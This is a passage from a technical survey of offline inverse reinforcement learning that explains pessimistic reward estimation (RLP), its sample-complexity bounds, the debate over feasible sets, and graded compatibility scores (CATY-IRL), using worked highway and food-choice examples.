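runs. For $\delta=0.05$ and $d=0.01$, this is about 229, compared with 298 from the simplified upper bound, so under $D_\infty$ no algorithm can avoid the cost of finding rare pairs. The argument is much weaker under $D$, because changing the reward on a rare pair hardly affects the distance.

The query bound of Metelli and colleagues implies that a learner needs at least about $(H^2SA/\varepsilon^2)(\ln(1/\delta)+S)$ trajectories to estimate every reward entry to within $\varepsilon$. If the behaviour policy visits all pairs equally often, IRLO's proof gives the same order for this goal, apart from the extra $\ln(1/\delta)$ and hidden logarithms. The comparison is rough, and the two results define feasibility differently, but it suggests that IRLO has little room for improvement when coverage is full and even.

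The same calculation for PIRLO gives $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$, which leaves a gap of $H^2$. The relaxation may account for part of the gap, since Lazzati and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the upper set without it. Whether inclusion monotonicity itself requires any of the extra data remains open.

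## Pessimistic reward estimates under limited coverage

Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, produces a reward, whereas PIRLO can only evaluate rewards it is given. The user chooses state values $V$ and disadvantages $A$, which together describe one possible motive for the expert, and RLP estimates the reward that the reward mapping assigns to them. It is designed to underestimate this reward where data are scarce.

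Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning. A planner that maximizes estimated value tends to pick actions with overestimated values, and overestimates are most likely for actions with few samples. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents pessimism as a remedy for the bias that poor coverage and scarce samples cause in value estimates. RLP applies this remedy when the reward is unknown, covering many possible rewards at once.

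### How RLP lowers a reward

RLP works from an annotated file, in which every recorded state comes with information about the expert's choice there. It estimates the transition probabilities $\hat p$ from the recorded frequencies, notes which actions the annotations attribute to the expert, and puts both into the reward mapping. Then it subtracts a penalty $b_h(s,a)$:

$$\hat r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{no annotation shows the expert taking } a\}-b_h(s,a).$$

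The penalty is

$$b_h(s,a)=C\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\,\hat\sigma^2}{N}}+\frac{HL}{N}+\frac{\varepsilon}{H}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}\right),\;H\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the pair appears at step $h$, or 1 if it never does, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the next state's value under $\hat p$. $C$ is a constant that Zhao and colleagues leave unspecified. $L$ is a logarithmic factor, at least 1, that grows with the number of motives under consideration and the required confidence.

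The first term is the usual sampling error of an average, and it is zero if the action always leads to equally valuable states. The second accounts for rare outcomes that the sample may have missed. The third is needed because the proof uses a finite grid of value functions, and the bound must also hold for those in between.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalty is at least as large as the error in the expected next value for every pair and every $V$ at once, so the estimated reward is never higher than the true one. This holds even if the annotations have gaps. When one of the expert's actions is missing from the file, RLP wrongly subtracts a disadvantage from it, which lowers the estimate further.

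For a pair with no data, RLP sets all the transition probabilities to zero, so the sum over next states disappears. The penalty reaches its cap, and the estimate is

$$\hat r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)-CH.$$

The value of any next state is at most $H$, so when $C\ge 1$ this estimate is no greater than the true reward, whichever state the action leads to.

Under the motive "wants a clear road" in the two-step lorry example, $V$ is 0.5 at the start, 1 on a clear road at step 2 and 0 behind a lorry. Carrying on and moving right each have a disadvantage of 0.3 relative to moving left. Suppose 1,000 drivers moved left, 100 carried on and none moved right. The table uses $C=1$ and $L=5$ and leaves out the small third term of the penalty.

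| Action at step 1 | Runs | Led to a clear road | Penalty | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left (driver's choice) | 1,000 | 100% | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.5 |
| Carry on | 100 | 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Move right | 0 | no data | 2 | −1.8 | between −0.8 and 0.2 |

### Measuring error along one policy

An estimate of −1.8 for moving right may be far from the truth, so a measure that takes the largest error over all pairs would never show RLP to be accurate. Zhao and colleagues instead measure error along an *evaluation policy* $\pi$, which the user picks. They compare the policy's values under the two rewards, averaged over the states it reaches:

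$$e_\pi(r,\hat r)=\max_h\sum_s d_h^\pi(s)\,\big|V_h^\pi(s;r)-V_h^\pi(s;\hat r)\big|,$$

where $d_h^\pi(s)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$. The error of RLP as a whole is the largest value of $e_\pi$ over all the motives $(V,A)$ in a set $\Theta$, also chosen by the user.

The measure becomes simpler when $\hat r$ is never above $r$. All the differences in value then have the same sign, and they are largest on average at the first step, where they include the whole run. So

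$$e_\pi(r,\hat r)=J(\pi;r)-J(\pi;\hat r),$$

the amount by which the estimate understates the policy's return. In the example, the estimated reward for carrying on along a clear road at step 2 is about 0.99. The driver's estimated return is −0.51 + 0.99 = 0.48, against a true return of 0.5, which gives an error of 0.02.

The two rewards in each comparison come from the same $V$ and $A$, whereas the Hausdorff distance matches each true reward with the nearest estimated reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that their measure is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance, and is sometimes larger, when both compare individual rewards in the same way. A user who asks for the reward of a driver who wants a clear road needs the estimate of that reward to be accurate, even if another reward in the estimated set is a good match for the true one.

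They also show that a distance measure from earlier work on online IRL is too coarse. It assigns distance zero to any two problems with the same expert policy, even if every action leads to one state in the first environment and a different state in the second.

### Why low estimates make planning safe

A small error along one policy does not by itself make a reward safe to plan with. Zhao and colleagues prove that it does when combined with the guarantee against overestimates. Suppose that

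- some policy $\pi$ falls short of the best return under the true reward $r$ by at most $\bar\varepsilon$, and $e_\pi(r,\hat r)\le\varepsilon$;
- $\hat r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)$ for every state, action and step.

Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that a planner finds with the estimated reward, within $\varepsilon'$ of the best return under $\hat r$. Then

$$J(\hat\pi;r)\ \ge\ J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\ \ge\ J(\pi;\hat r)-\varepsilon'\ \ge\ J(\pi;r)-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi';r)-\bar\varepsilon-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'.$$

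The first step uses the second condition, that the true reward is at least as high as the estimate whatever the new policy does. The published bound has $2\bar\varepsilon$, but this derivation shows that $\bar\varepsilon$ is enough. If the evaluation policy is the expert's, $\bar\varepsilon$ is zero, because the expert is optimal for every reward that the mapping produces.

Without the second condition, a planner can choose the worse action. Suppose there is no penalty and moving right in fact always leads to a clear road. The true reward for moving right is 0.5 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.8, and the total is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2. But nobody in the data moved right, so the estimate assigns the next state a value of 0, and the estimated reward is 0.5 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. On the real road, a planner using this estimate computes a total of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for moving right and 0.5 for moving left. It moves right and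 gets 0.3 less true reward than it would by moving left, even though the estimate is exact along the driver's own path. In longer runs, the omitted value can approach the number of steps left, and so can the loss. With the penalty, the estimated total for moving right is about −0.8, so the planner moves left.

RLP does not help the planner find a good policy for the real environment. A planner that knows the transitions can compute one, and a planner that can experiment can learn one. A planner limited to the same dataset faces a second offline problem, with its own coverage requirement. Even this planner does not need data on every alternative, because the chain requires only that $\hat\pi$ do nearly as well as $\pi$ under $\hat r$.

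### How many trajectories RLP needs

Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues assumes that the evaluation policy has an average concentrability coefficient of at most $C^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, RLP then never overestimates any reward and has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, for all motives in $\Theta$, once the file contains about

$$\frac{H^4SC^*\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, up to constants and other logarithms. A smaller term, proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, matters mainly if the expert randomises and the annotations are samples of the expert's actions. It grows as the expert's least likely action gets rarer, since RLP needs to see that action at least once.

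The *covering number* $\mathcal N$ measures how many different value functions the user allows. It is the number of grid points needed to come within $\varepsilon/H$ of every $V_h$ in $\Theta$, in every state. Disadvantages don't affect $\mathcal N$, because RLP copies them into the reward without multiplying them by any estimate. For a finite list of motives, $\log\mathcal N$ is at most the logarithm of the length of the list. For all possible motives, $\log\mathcal N$ is of order $S\log(H/\varepsilon)$, but it can be much smaller if the value functions have structure, for example if they are all combinations of a few features.

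The next table evaluates the formula for the highway data, where an error of 40 over a run again means 0.1 per step.

| $C^*$ | $\varepsilon$ | Four motives | All motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.8 billion | 850 billion |
| 20 | 40 | 35 billion | 17 trillion |
| 1 | 20 | 7.1 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| 20 | 20 | 142 billion | 74 trillion |

The required sample size grows in proportion to $C^*$. Halving the target error quadruples it for a fixed list of reward functions, and slightly more than quadruples it for all reward functions, because the grid that approximates them must be finer.

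The exponents come from adding up the penalties along the evaluation policy. After $n$ runs, a pair that the behaviour policy visits with probability $d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)$ has a penalty of about $H\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/(n\,d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a))}$. Weighting each penalty by the evaluation policy's own visits and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^{\pi}\,H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{n\,d_h^{\pi^b}}}\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{n}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi}\;\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi}{d_h^{\pi^b}}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{H^4SC^*\log\mathcal N}{n}}.$$

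The second square root contains probabilities that add up to 1 at each of the $H$ steps, and the third contains the ratios that define $C^*$. Unlike the bounds for IRLO and PIRLO, this bound doesn't include the minimum visitation probability $d_{\min}$. RLP doesn't have to find the whole support, because missing a rare state-action pair adds little error if the evaluation policy seldom visits it.

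When the evaluation policy is the expert and all the rewards considered lie between −1 and 1, Theorem 4.4 replaces $H^4$ with $H^3$. The proof of Theorem 4.3 bounds the variance of the next value by about $H^2$ at each of $H$ steps, which gives a sum of order $H^3$. Along the expert's path these fluctuations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total reward. That total lies between $-H$ and $H$, so the sum is only of order $H^2$.

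The full saving applies only when the error $\varepsilon$ is small. The theorem has a second term of order $H^3SC^*\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon$, which exceeds the first when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. For the highway table with $\varepsilon=40$, the requirement falls by a factor of about 10 rather than the full 400.

Apart from $\log\mathcal N$, the $H^3$ rate equals the rate Xie and colleagues proved for offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. That seems fair for a short list of motives. For all motives at once, $\log\mathcal N$ adds a factor of about $S$, and the comparison also depends on accepting a target that concerns only one policy's path. Their online version needs about $H^4SA\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when $\varepsilon$ is very small, and its error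 bound holds for every evaluation policy simultaneously. As in reinforcement learning, exploring therefore needs fewer trajectories than learning offline once $C^*$ exceeds $A$.

### How close the bounds are

Zhao and colleagues also prove that any method with error at most $\varepsilon$ over all motives needs, on some problem, at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^2SC^*\min(S,A)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

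trajectories. The bound holds for methods that succeed with probability at least 2/3, whether or not they avoid overestimates.

Their hard problems contain one critical state-action pair, which the evaluation policy always visits and the behaviour policy visits about once in $C^*\min(S,A)$ runs. As in the query bound of Metelli and colleagues, the pair's transition probabilities follow one of exponentially many slightly different patterns. Telling these apart takes on the order of $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ visits, so the bound is on the order of $C^*\min(S,A)H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The factor $\min(S,A)$ appears because the critical state is one of several that follow the start, each reached by a different action, so their number cannot exceed the number of states or the number of actions.

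For all motives, the upper bound is of order $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$. When there are at least as many actions as states, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of $H^2$ and logarithmic factors. Most problems have more states than actions, which widens the gap by the ratio of states to actions, or about 27 with 80 states and 3 actions.

The lower bound can probably be improved. A single rare pair adds only a fraction $1/(HS)$ of its ratio to the average coefficient, so the behaviour policy could visit the critical pair once in about $C^*HS$ runs while the coefficient stays of order $C^*$. The same argument would then give a lower bound of $H^3S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$, which is within a factor of $H$ of the upper bound for any number of actions.

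The informal statement of the theorem allows any $C^*\ge 1$, but the formal statement requires $C^*\ge 2$, so the formal theorem does not cover data that come only from a deterministic expert.

### When the expert generated all the data

If a deterministic expert is both the behaviour policy and the evaluation policy, $C^*=1$ always suffices. The average form can fall below 1. For example, a driver who reaches only 20 of the 80 highway states at each step has a coefficient of 0.25.

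Zhao and colleagues use $C^*=1$ for all expert-only data, which gives a bound of about $H^3S\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. If the expert randomises, both the coefficient and the bound can be up to $A$ times as large. The coefficient is 3 for an expert who randomises among all three manoeuvres in every state at every step.

This requirement is modest given that the data contain no alternatives, but the guarantee is also limited. It ensures that the estimate is close to the true reward along the expert's path. For all other pairs, it ensures only that the estimate is not too high, so even an estimate of minus one million would satisfy it.

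Suppose the file contains only the 1,000 runs in which the driver moved left. For the motive "wants a clear road", the estimated reward for moving left is still −0.51, but the estimated reward for carrying on is −1.8 instead of the true 0. Moving left is then already the better action at step 1, so the estimate no longer includes the sacrifice that defines this motive. Lazzati and colleagues proved this restriction for certain rewards under expert-only data. RLP lets the user ask for a motive that involves a sacrifice, but without data on the alternative, it returns a reward that doesn't involve one.

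### The dispute over the target

Lazzati and colleagues object to RLP's learning target, the reward mapping, which uses the older definition of feasibility. They consider that definition unrealistic unless the data cover everything. Under partial coverage, RLP returns rewards that make the expert only nearly optimal, and even this requires the behaviour policy to be close enough to the expert's. They find these limitations hard to reconcile with the fact that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert exactly optimal, whatever the data cover.

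For example, the true reward for the motive "indifferent" is zero everywhere. Suppose that 1,000 people in the data carried on and only 100 moved left, which is what the expert would do. With the same constants as before, RLP's estimates at step 1 are −0.01 for carrying on and −0.1 for moving left. The estimated reward for the expert's choice at that step is 0.09 lower purely because fewer people made it. If most of the data had come from the expert, the expert's action would have had the smaller penalty.

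With the expert as evaluation policy, RLP's estimate $\hat r$ makes the expert within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every transition model that agrees with the true one on the covered pairs. Take any such model, and let $r'$ be the reward that the mapping would give for the same $V$ and $A$ under that model. The estimate $\hat r$ is never above $r'$ either, because the penalty for an unseen pair allows for any next state. No policy can collect more than the average of $V_1$ under $r'$, so none can under $\hat r$, and the expert collects at least that average minus $\varepsilon$ under $\hat r$. PIRLO certifies a reward only if the shortfall is exactly zero under all the models it considers, while RLP accepts a small one.

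The rest of the objection depends partly on the amount of data. Lazzati and colleagues point out that RLP cannot recover its target exactly under partial coverage. This is true of state-action pairs the behaviour policy never visits, whose estimates stay at $V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)-CH$ however much data is collected. Along a covered path, however, $\varepsilon$ in Theorem 4.3 can shrink as data accumulate. Estimating the 0/−1 reward is an easier problem, since that reward only restates the expert's policy. RLP estimates a reward for each motive the user names and bounds the loss from planning with it.

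The choice between PIRLO and RLP depends on the purpose. RLP is unsuitable for testing whether a proposed reward explains the expert's behaviour, because its penalties distort the comparison between actions. It is more useful for planning, because it gives up exactness to provide a reward with a planning guarantee, while PIRLO only tests proposed rewards. RLP also allows experts who randomise, which the theory behind PIRLO does not.

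The penalty also makes it harder to search RLP's set of rewards for one with some further property. The true mapping is linear in $V$ and $A$, so the average of two rewards it produces is also in the set. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) notes that RLP's penalty is nonlinear and makes its set non-convex, so averages may fall outside it. The linear-programming method proposed in the same paper has a comparable sample complexity, though for discounted processes, and its solution set is a polyhedron, which linear inequalities describe completely.

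### Carrying the reward to another environment

The same argument gives a guarantee for a different environment with the same states and actions. Let $p$ be the transition model of the *source* environment, where the data come from, and $p'$ that of the *target*, where someone wants to use the reward. Zhao and colleagues call a target policy $\pi'$ *weakly transferable* with coefficient $C^{w}$ if

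$$\frac{d_h^{p',\pi'}(s,a)}{d_h^{p,\pi^b}(s,a)}\le C^{w}\quad\text{for every state, action and step.}$$

The numerator is how often $\pi'$ visits the pair in the target, and the denominator is how often the behaviour policy visited it in the source. The condition is the worst-case form of concentrability, with the two policies acting in different environments.

If some nearly optimal policy for the true reward in the target meets this condition, RLP's estimate is safe to plan with there, with the same bound on the loss as before, once the source data contain about $H^4SAC^{w}\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. In the proof, the estimate is still at or below the true reward on every pair, and only the weights in the sum of penalties change. The factor $A$ allows for target policies that randomise over all actions. The same proof works without this factor for a deterministic policy,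 which visits at most one action per state.

On the second road from the earlier example, the lorry turns off with probability 0.9, so a driver who wants a clear road should carry on. If the source data contain only the expert's runs, no run carries on at step 1, so $C^{w}$ is infinite and the guarantee does not apply. The estimate for carrying on is −1.8, so the planner moves left and earns 0.5 under the true reward instead of 0.9.

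If the data also include the 100 runs of people who carried on, and those still behind the lorry at step 2 moved left, then carrying on makes up one eleventh of the choices at step 1, so $C^{w}$ is 11. The planner estimates a total of about 0.69 for carrying on and 0.48 for moving left, so it correctly chooses to carry on. For a driver who enjoys moving left, the best action is the same on both roads, so the expert's own runs are enough. Additional data matter when the driver's motive calls for new behaviour in the new environment.

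Checking the condition requires choosing a motive, because the best policy in the target depends on the reward. The guarantee also holds only for that motive. If the user asks for the reward of a driver who wants a clear road, planning will serve that motive well, even if the observed driver had a different one. We can conclude that the plan matches what the expert would do on the new road only if we assume, as Metelli and colleagues did in 2021, that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target. Zhao and colleagues expect this assumption to hold only approximately in many practical cases, when the two environments are very similar.

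## Large state spaces and graded compatibility

The sample sizes for IRLO, PIRLO and RLP all grow with the number of states. If the highway table used all 25 numbers in the original log, each in five bands, it would have $5^{25}$ states, about 300 quadrillion, and the recordings would miss almost all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles problems of this size by assuming structure that lets the learner generalise from seen states to unseen ones. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that linearity, though a strong assumption of this kind, is too weak for learning the feasible set. They propose scoring each reward by how far the expert falls short of the optimum under that reward.

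### Linear MDPs

In a *linear MDP*, a known function $\phi$ describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, its *features*. Transitions and rewards are both linear in these features:

$$p_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\mu_h(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h.$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$ or $\theta_h$. If the features of each state-action pair are non-negative and add up to 1, they act as mixing weights. For example, a lane change in drizzle might be 70% "lane change on a dry road" and 30% "lane change on a wet road", and its next-state probabilities are then a 70/30 mixture of the next-state probabilities of those two. An ordinary table is a special case that has one feature for every state-action pair, so $d=SA$.

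Substituting both formulas into the equation for the Q-function gives

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}w_h^{\pi},\qquad w_h^{\pi}=\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

For any policy, $d$ numbers per step therefore determine the value of every action in every state. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that because state-action pairs share parameters, data on one pair also carry information about others. When rewards are observed, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy then depends on $d$ instead of the number of states.

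### One unseen choice can collapse the set

Linearity restricts the rewards and the transitions, but not the expert's policy. Lazzati and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that the feasible set is therefore unlearnable in large problems. Even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query the expert's action in any state it chooses, the learner must query all $S$ states in the worst case.

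The proof uses a problem with one step, two actions and $S$ possible starting states. The single feature is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$ in every state, so a reward is just a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, which the expert receives for taking $a_1$ anywhere. Consider two experts:

- One takes $a_1$ in every state. This is optimal whenever $\theta\ge 0$, so the feasible set is the whole range from 0 to 1.
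- The other takes $a_1$ everywhere except in one state $s_j$, where it takes $a_2$. The other states require $\theta\ge 0$ and $s_j$ requires $\theta\le 0$, so only the zero reward is feasible.

A learner that skips a state cannot tell whether it is observing the first expert or one who departs from $a_1$ in that state. The two experts' feasible sets are a fixed distance apart, so no single estimate is close to both. The learner therefore fails for one of the experts at least half the time. Transitions do not matter because the problem has only one step.

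This argument gives exactly $S$ queries if the learner chooses states by a fixed rule. A learner that chooses at random may be able to skip a few. If it makes $m$ queries, some state has at most an $m/S$ chance of being queried, and the same comparison then requires $m\ge(1-2\delta)S$, which is 90% of the states at $\delta=0.05$. An offline learner is worse off because it can't choose which states it sees. If each recording shows one of a million equally likely states, it takes about 14.4 million recordings on average to see them all.

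The same collapse can happen with more features and steps. In each state the expert reaches, the weights $w_h$ must rank the expert's action at least as high as every alternative. If only zero weights do this at every step, only the zero reward is feasible. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, state a version of this condition that pools features across states, so it implies collapse in some cases where none occurs. Suppose there is one feature, with value 0.5 for the expert's action and 0 for the alternative in one state, and 1 for the expert's action and 0.75 for the alternative in another. No single cut-off separates the expert's values from the alternatives', but any positive weight makes the expert optimal in both states.

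The same paper attributes the difficulty to learning the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, about $H^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ exploration trajectories are enough to estimate the feasible set, however many states there are. Assuming that nearby states have similar features does not remove the dependence on $S$, since the expert may still act differently in them. Assuming that the features of the expert's chosen actions vary smoothly across states does help. The learner can then recover the whole policy by querying the expert on a grid of states, although the grid must be very fine if different actions have similar features.

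*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for imitation. If the learner's model can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not its policy, any offline method needs data that grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the class of possible expert policies. An imitator can avoid this by asking the expert what to do in the states the imitator itself visits. Such queries don't remove the difficulty for the feasible set, because the learner in Theorem 3.1 can already ask about any state.

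### Scoring a reward by the expert's shortfall

The feasible set is fragile because a single departure from optimal behaviour is enough to exclude a reward. Suppose a million starting states are equally likely and the expert takes $a_2$ in only one of them. Under the reward $\theta=1$, the expert earns 0.999999 on average and the best policy earns 1, so the reward is infeasible even though the expert falls short by only a millionth.

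Lazzati and colleagues measure this shortfall and call it the *(non)compatibility* of the reward with the expert:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi;r)-J(\pi^E;r).$$

A score of zero means the reward is feasible, and larger scores mean it fits the expert's behavior less well. In the paper's example, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a soup, and eats the muffin. The first two rows below are the rewards the paper compares. The third is a variant it also discusses, and the last two are rescaled versions of the second.

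| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | (Non)compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $r_1$ with cake and soup swapped | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| $r_2$ divided by 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $r_2$ divided by 100, plus 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Neither $r_1$ nor $r_2$ is feasible, since both make the cake the best choice. But $r_1$ makes the muffin nearly as good, while $r_2$ makes it worthless. Membership in the feasible set doesn't capture this difference, but the scores of 0.01 and 1 do.

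Planning with a low-scoring reward can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the expert values the muffin at 1, the cake at 0.99 and the soup at −1. A planner using $r_1$ picks the cake, which is almost as good as the muffin, but a planner using the swapped version picks the soup. Both rewards have the same score because the expert's choice of the muffin doesn't show how the cake compares with the soup.

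The last two rows show a further weakness. Dividing a reward by 100 doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it divides the score by 100, so any reward passes any positive threshold if it is scaled down enough. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on scale and consider the ratio of the expert's return to the best return as an alternative. Scaling the reward doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. The reward in the final row has a ratio of 0.99, the same as $r_1$, although it ranks the three foods exactly as $r_2$ does. Dividing the shortfall by the gap between the best and worst possible returns would remove both problems, but one disastrous option could then make every ordinary mistake look negligible. In practice, a user has to put the candidate rewards on a common scale before comparing their scores.

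### Classifying one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues use the score to turn IRL into a classification problem. The user supplies a candidate reward and a threshold $\Delta$, and the algorithm accepts the reward if its estimated score is at most $\Delta$. With exact scores and $\Delta=0$, it would accept exactly the feasible rewards. With a larger threshold, it also accepts rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal.

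Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. With $\Delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the algorithm correctly accepts rewards that score below 0.08 and correctly rejects those above 0.12. Between these values it may go wrong either way. The user can choose which error to avoid by moving the cut-off:

- A cut-off of 0.08 accepts no reward with a true score above 0.1, and it still accepts every reward that scores 0.06 or less.
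- A cut-off of 0.12 accepts every reward that scores 0.1 or less, and none that scores above 0.14.

The classifier can't certify that a reward is exactly feasible. For $\Delta=0$, the strict cut-off would be $-\varepsilon$, and almost no estimate falls that low because true scores are never negative. PIRLO can certify exact feasibility, but the number of samples it needs depends on the number of states.

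The online algorithm, *CATY-IRL* (short for "CompATibility for IRL"), estimates the two returns in the score separately. For the expert's return, it averages the candidate reward over the expert's recorded trajectories. For the best return, it first explores the environment with a *reward-free* method, which gathers enough data to plan well for any reward that someone names afterwards. In a linear MDP, it can score all linear rewards accurately from about

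$$\frac{H^3d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\ \text{ expert trajectories and }\ \frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{ exploratory ones,}$$

up to constants and other logarithms. Neither number depends on how many states there are. The algorithm needs only the expert's average return, and a choice in a state that comes up once in a million runs hardly affects that.

### Best and worst scores from a fixed dataset

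An offline learner may be unable to determine the best return, as the two environments that produce identical data showed. Lazzati and colleagues therefore give each reward two scores. The *best* and *worst (non)compatibility* are the smallest and largest shortfalls over the set $\mathcal P_b$ of transition models that agree with the true one wherever the behaviour policy goes:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}^{\,\mathrm{best}}(r)=\min_{p'\in\mathcal P_b}\overline{\mathcal C}_{p'}(r),\qquad \overline{\mathcal C}^{\,\mathrm{worst}}(r)=\max_{p'\in\mathcal P_b}\overline{\mathcal C}_{p'}(r).$$

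Here $\overline{\mathcal C}_{p'}(r)$ is the expert's shortfall if $p'$ is the true model. A reward whose worst score is zero belongs to the sub-feasible set, and one whose best score is zero belongs to the super-feasible set. (The paper prints this chain of inclusions in reverse order.)

Given a threshold $\Delta$, a reward is acceptable under every model if its worst score is at most $\Delta$, and under no model if its best score exceeds $\Delta$. The next table uses the earlier example, in which every trajectory is $s_0$, $a_1$, $s_1$, $a_1$ and the result of taking $a_2$ in $s_0$ is unknown.

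| Reward | Best | Worst | Exactly feasible? | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for the expert's action, −1 for the other | 0 | 0 | certain | yes |
| 0.05 in $s_2$, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.05 | undecided | yes |
| 0.1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ at step 1, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | excluded | yes |
| 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$, 0 in $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | undecided | undecided |
| 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ at step 1, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | excluded | no |

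In the second row, the tolerance settles a case that the feasible set leaves open, because the expert loses at most 0.05 by not taking $a_2$, wherever it leads. In the fourth row, the expert could lose a whole unit by not taking $a_2$, depending on the unknown transition, so only a much larger tolerance or data on $a_2$ would settle the case.

### How CATY-OFF-IRL works

*CATY-OFF-IRL*, the offline version, estimates both scores as follows.

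1. It averages the candidate reward over the expert's trajectories to estimate the expert's return.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from the behaviour data, as IRLO does.
3. It runs extended value iteration twice, once with the best and once with the worst next state for every unrecorded action. Unlike IRLO, it chooses the best action in every state, including those the expert reaches.
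4. The value of the starting state in each pass is the highest or lowest optimal return that the data allow. The algorithm subtracts the expert's return from each to get the worst and best scores.
5. It compares both scores with the threshold and returns two yes-or-no answers.

CATY-OFF-IRL's running time is of the same order as IRLO's. But IRLO checks the expert's action separately in every state the expert reaches, whereas CATY-OFF-IRL compares total returns, which doesn't require knowing the expert's action in each state.

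In the example used for IRLO, under the reward "wants a clear road", moving left earns 0.5, carrying on earns 0.2, and moving right, which does not appear in the data, earns between 0 and 1. The optimal return is therefore 1 in the optimistic pass and 0.5 in the pessimistic one, so the worst score is 0.5 and the best is 0. If moving right carries a penalty of 0.45, its highest return is 0.55 and the worst score falls to 0.05. IRLO would still classify this reward as undecided, but CATY-OFF-IRL accepts it at a threshold of 0.1.

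The graded score also reduces the errors IRLO makes near the boundary. Suppose moving right has a penalty of 0.5 and the lorry turns off 52% of the time, so the driver's true shortfall is 0.02. With 100 runs, IRLO wrongly certifies this reward about 38% of the time. CATY-OFF-IRL, with a threshold of 0.1, correctly accepts it about 95% of the time, because the estimated score exceeds the threshold only if the lorry turns off in more than 60% of the runs.

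Theorem 6.3 gives the amount of data required. To estimate both scores to within $\varepsilon$ for all rewards at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{H^4\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,d_{\min}}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-d_{\min})\big)}$$

behaviour trajectories and about $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ expert trajectories, up to constants and other logarithms. As before, $d_{\min}$ is the behaviour policy's smallest non-zero visitation probability, and the second term is the cost of finding every pair that policy can reach.

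The first term follows from a calculation of the estimation error. After $n$ runs, a pair with visitation probability $d_{\min}$ appears about $nd_{\min}$ times, so the error in its expected next value is about $H\sqrt{S/(nd_{\min})}$. The best policy for the candidate reward may visit such a pair at every one of the $H$ steps, so the total error can reach about $H^2\sqrt{S/(nd_{\min})}$. Setting this to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives $H^4S/(\varepsilon^2d_{\min})$.

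For a single reward, the theorem replaces the factor $S+\log(1/\delta)$ with $H\log(1/\delta)$, because the proof splits the data into a separate part for each step. The expert data needed fall to about $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The behaviour data needed fall only if the problem has many more states than steps. The highway table has 80 states and 400 steps, so the bound for all rewards is smaller, even for a user testing just one. With equal visits to all pairs, $\delta=0.05$ and an error of 40 over the run, this bound is about 950 billion trajectories before constants, the same as for IRLO. Grading the rewards therefore doesn't reduce the worst-case amount of data needed to learn the transitions in a table.

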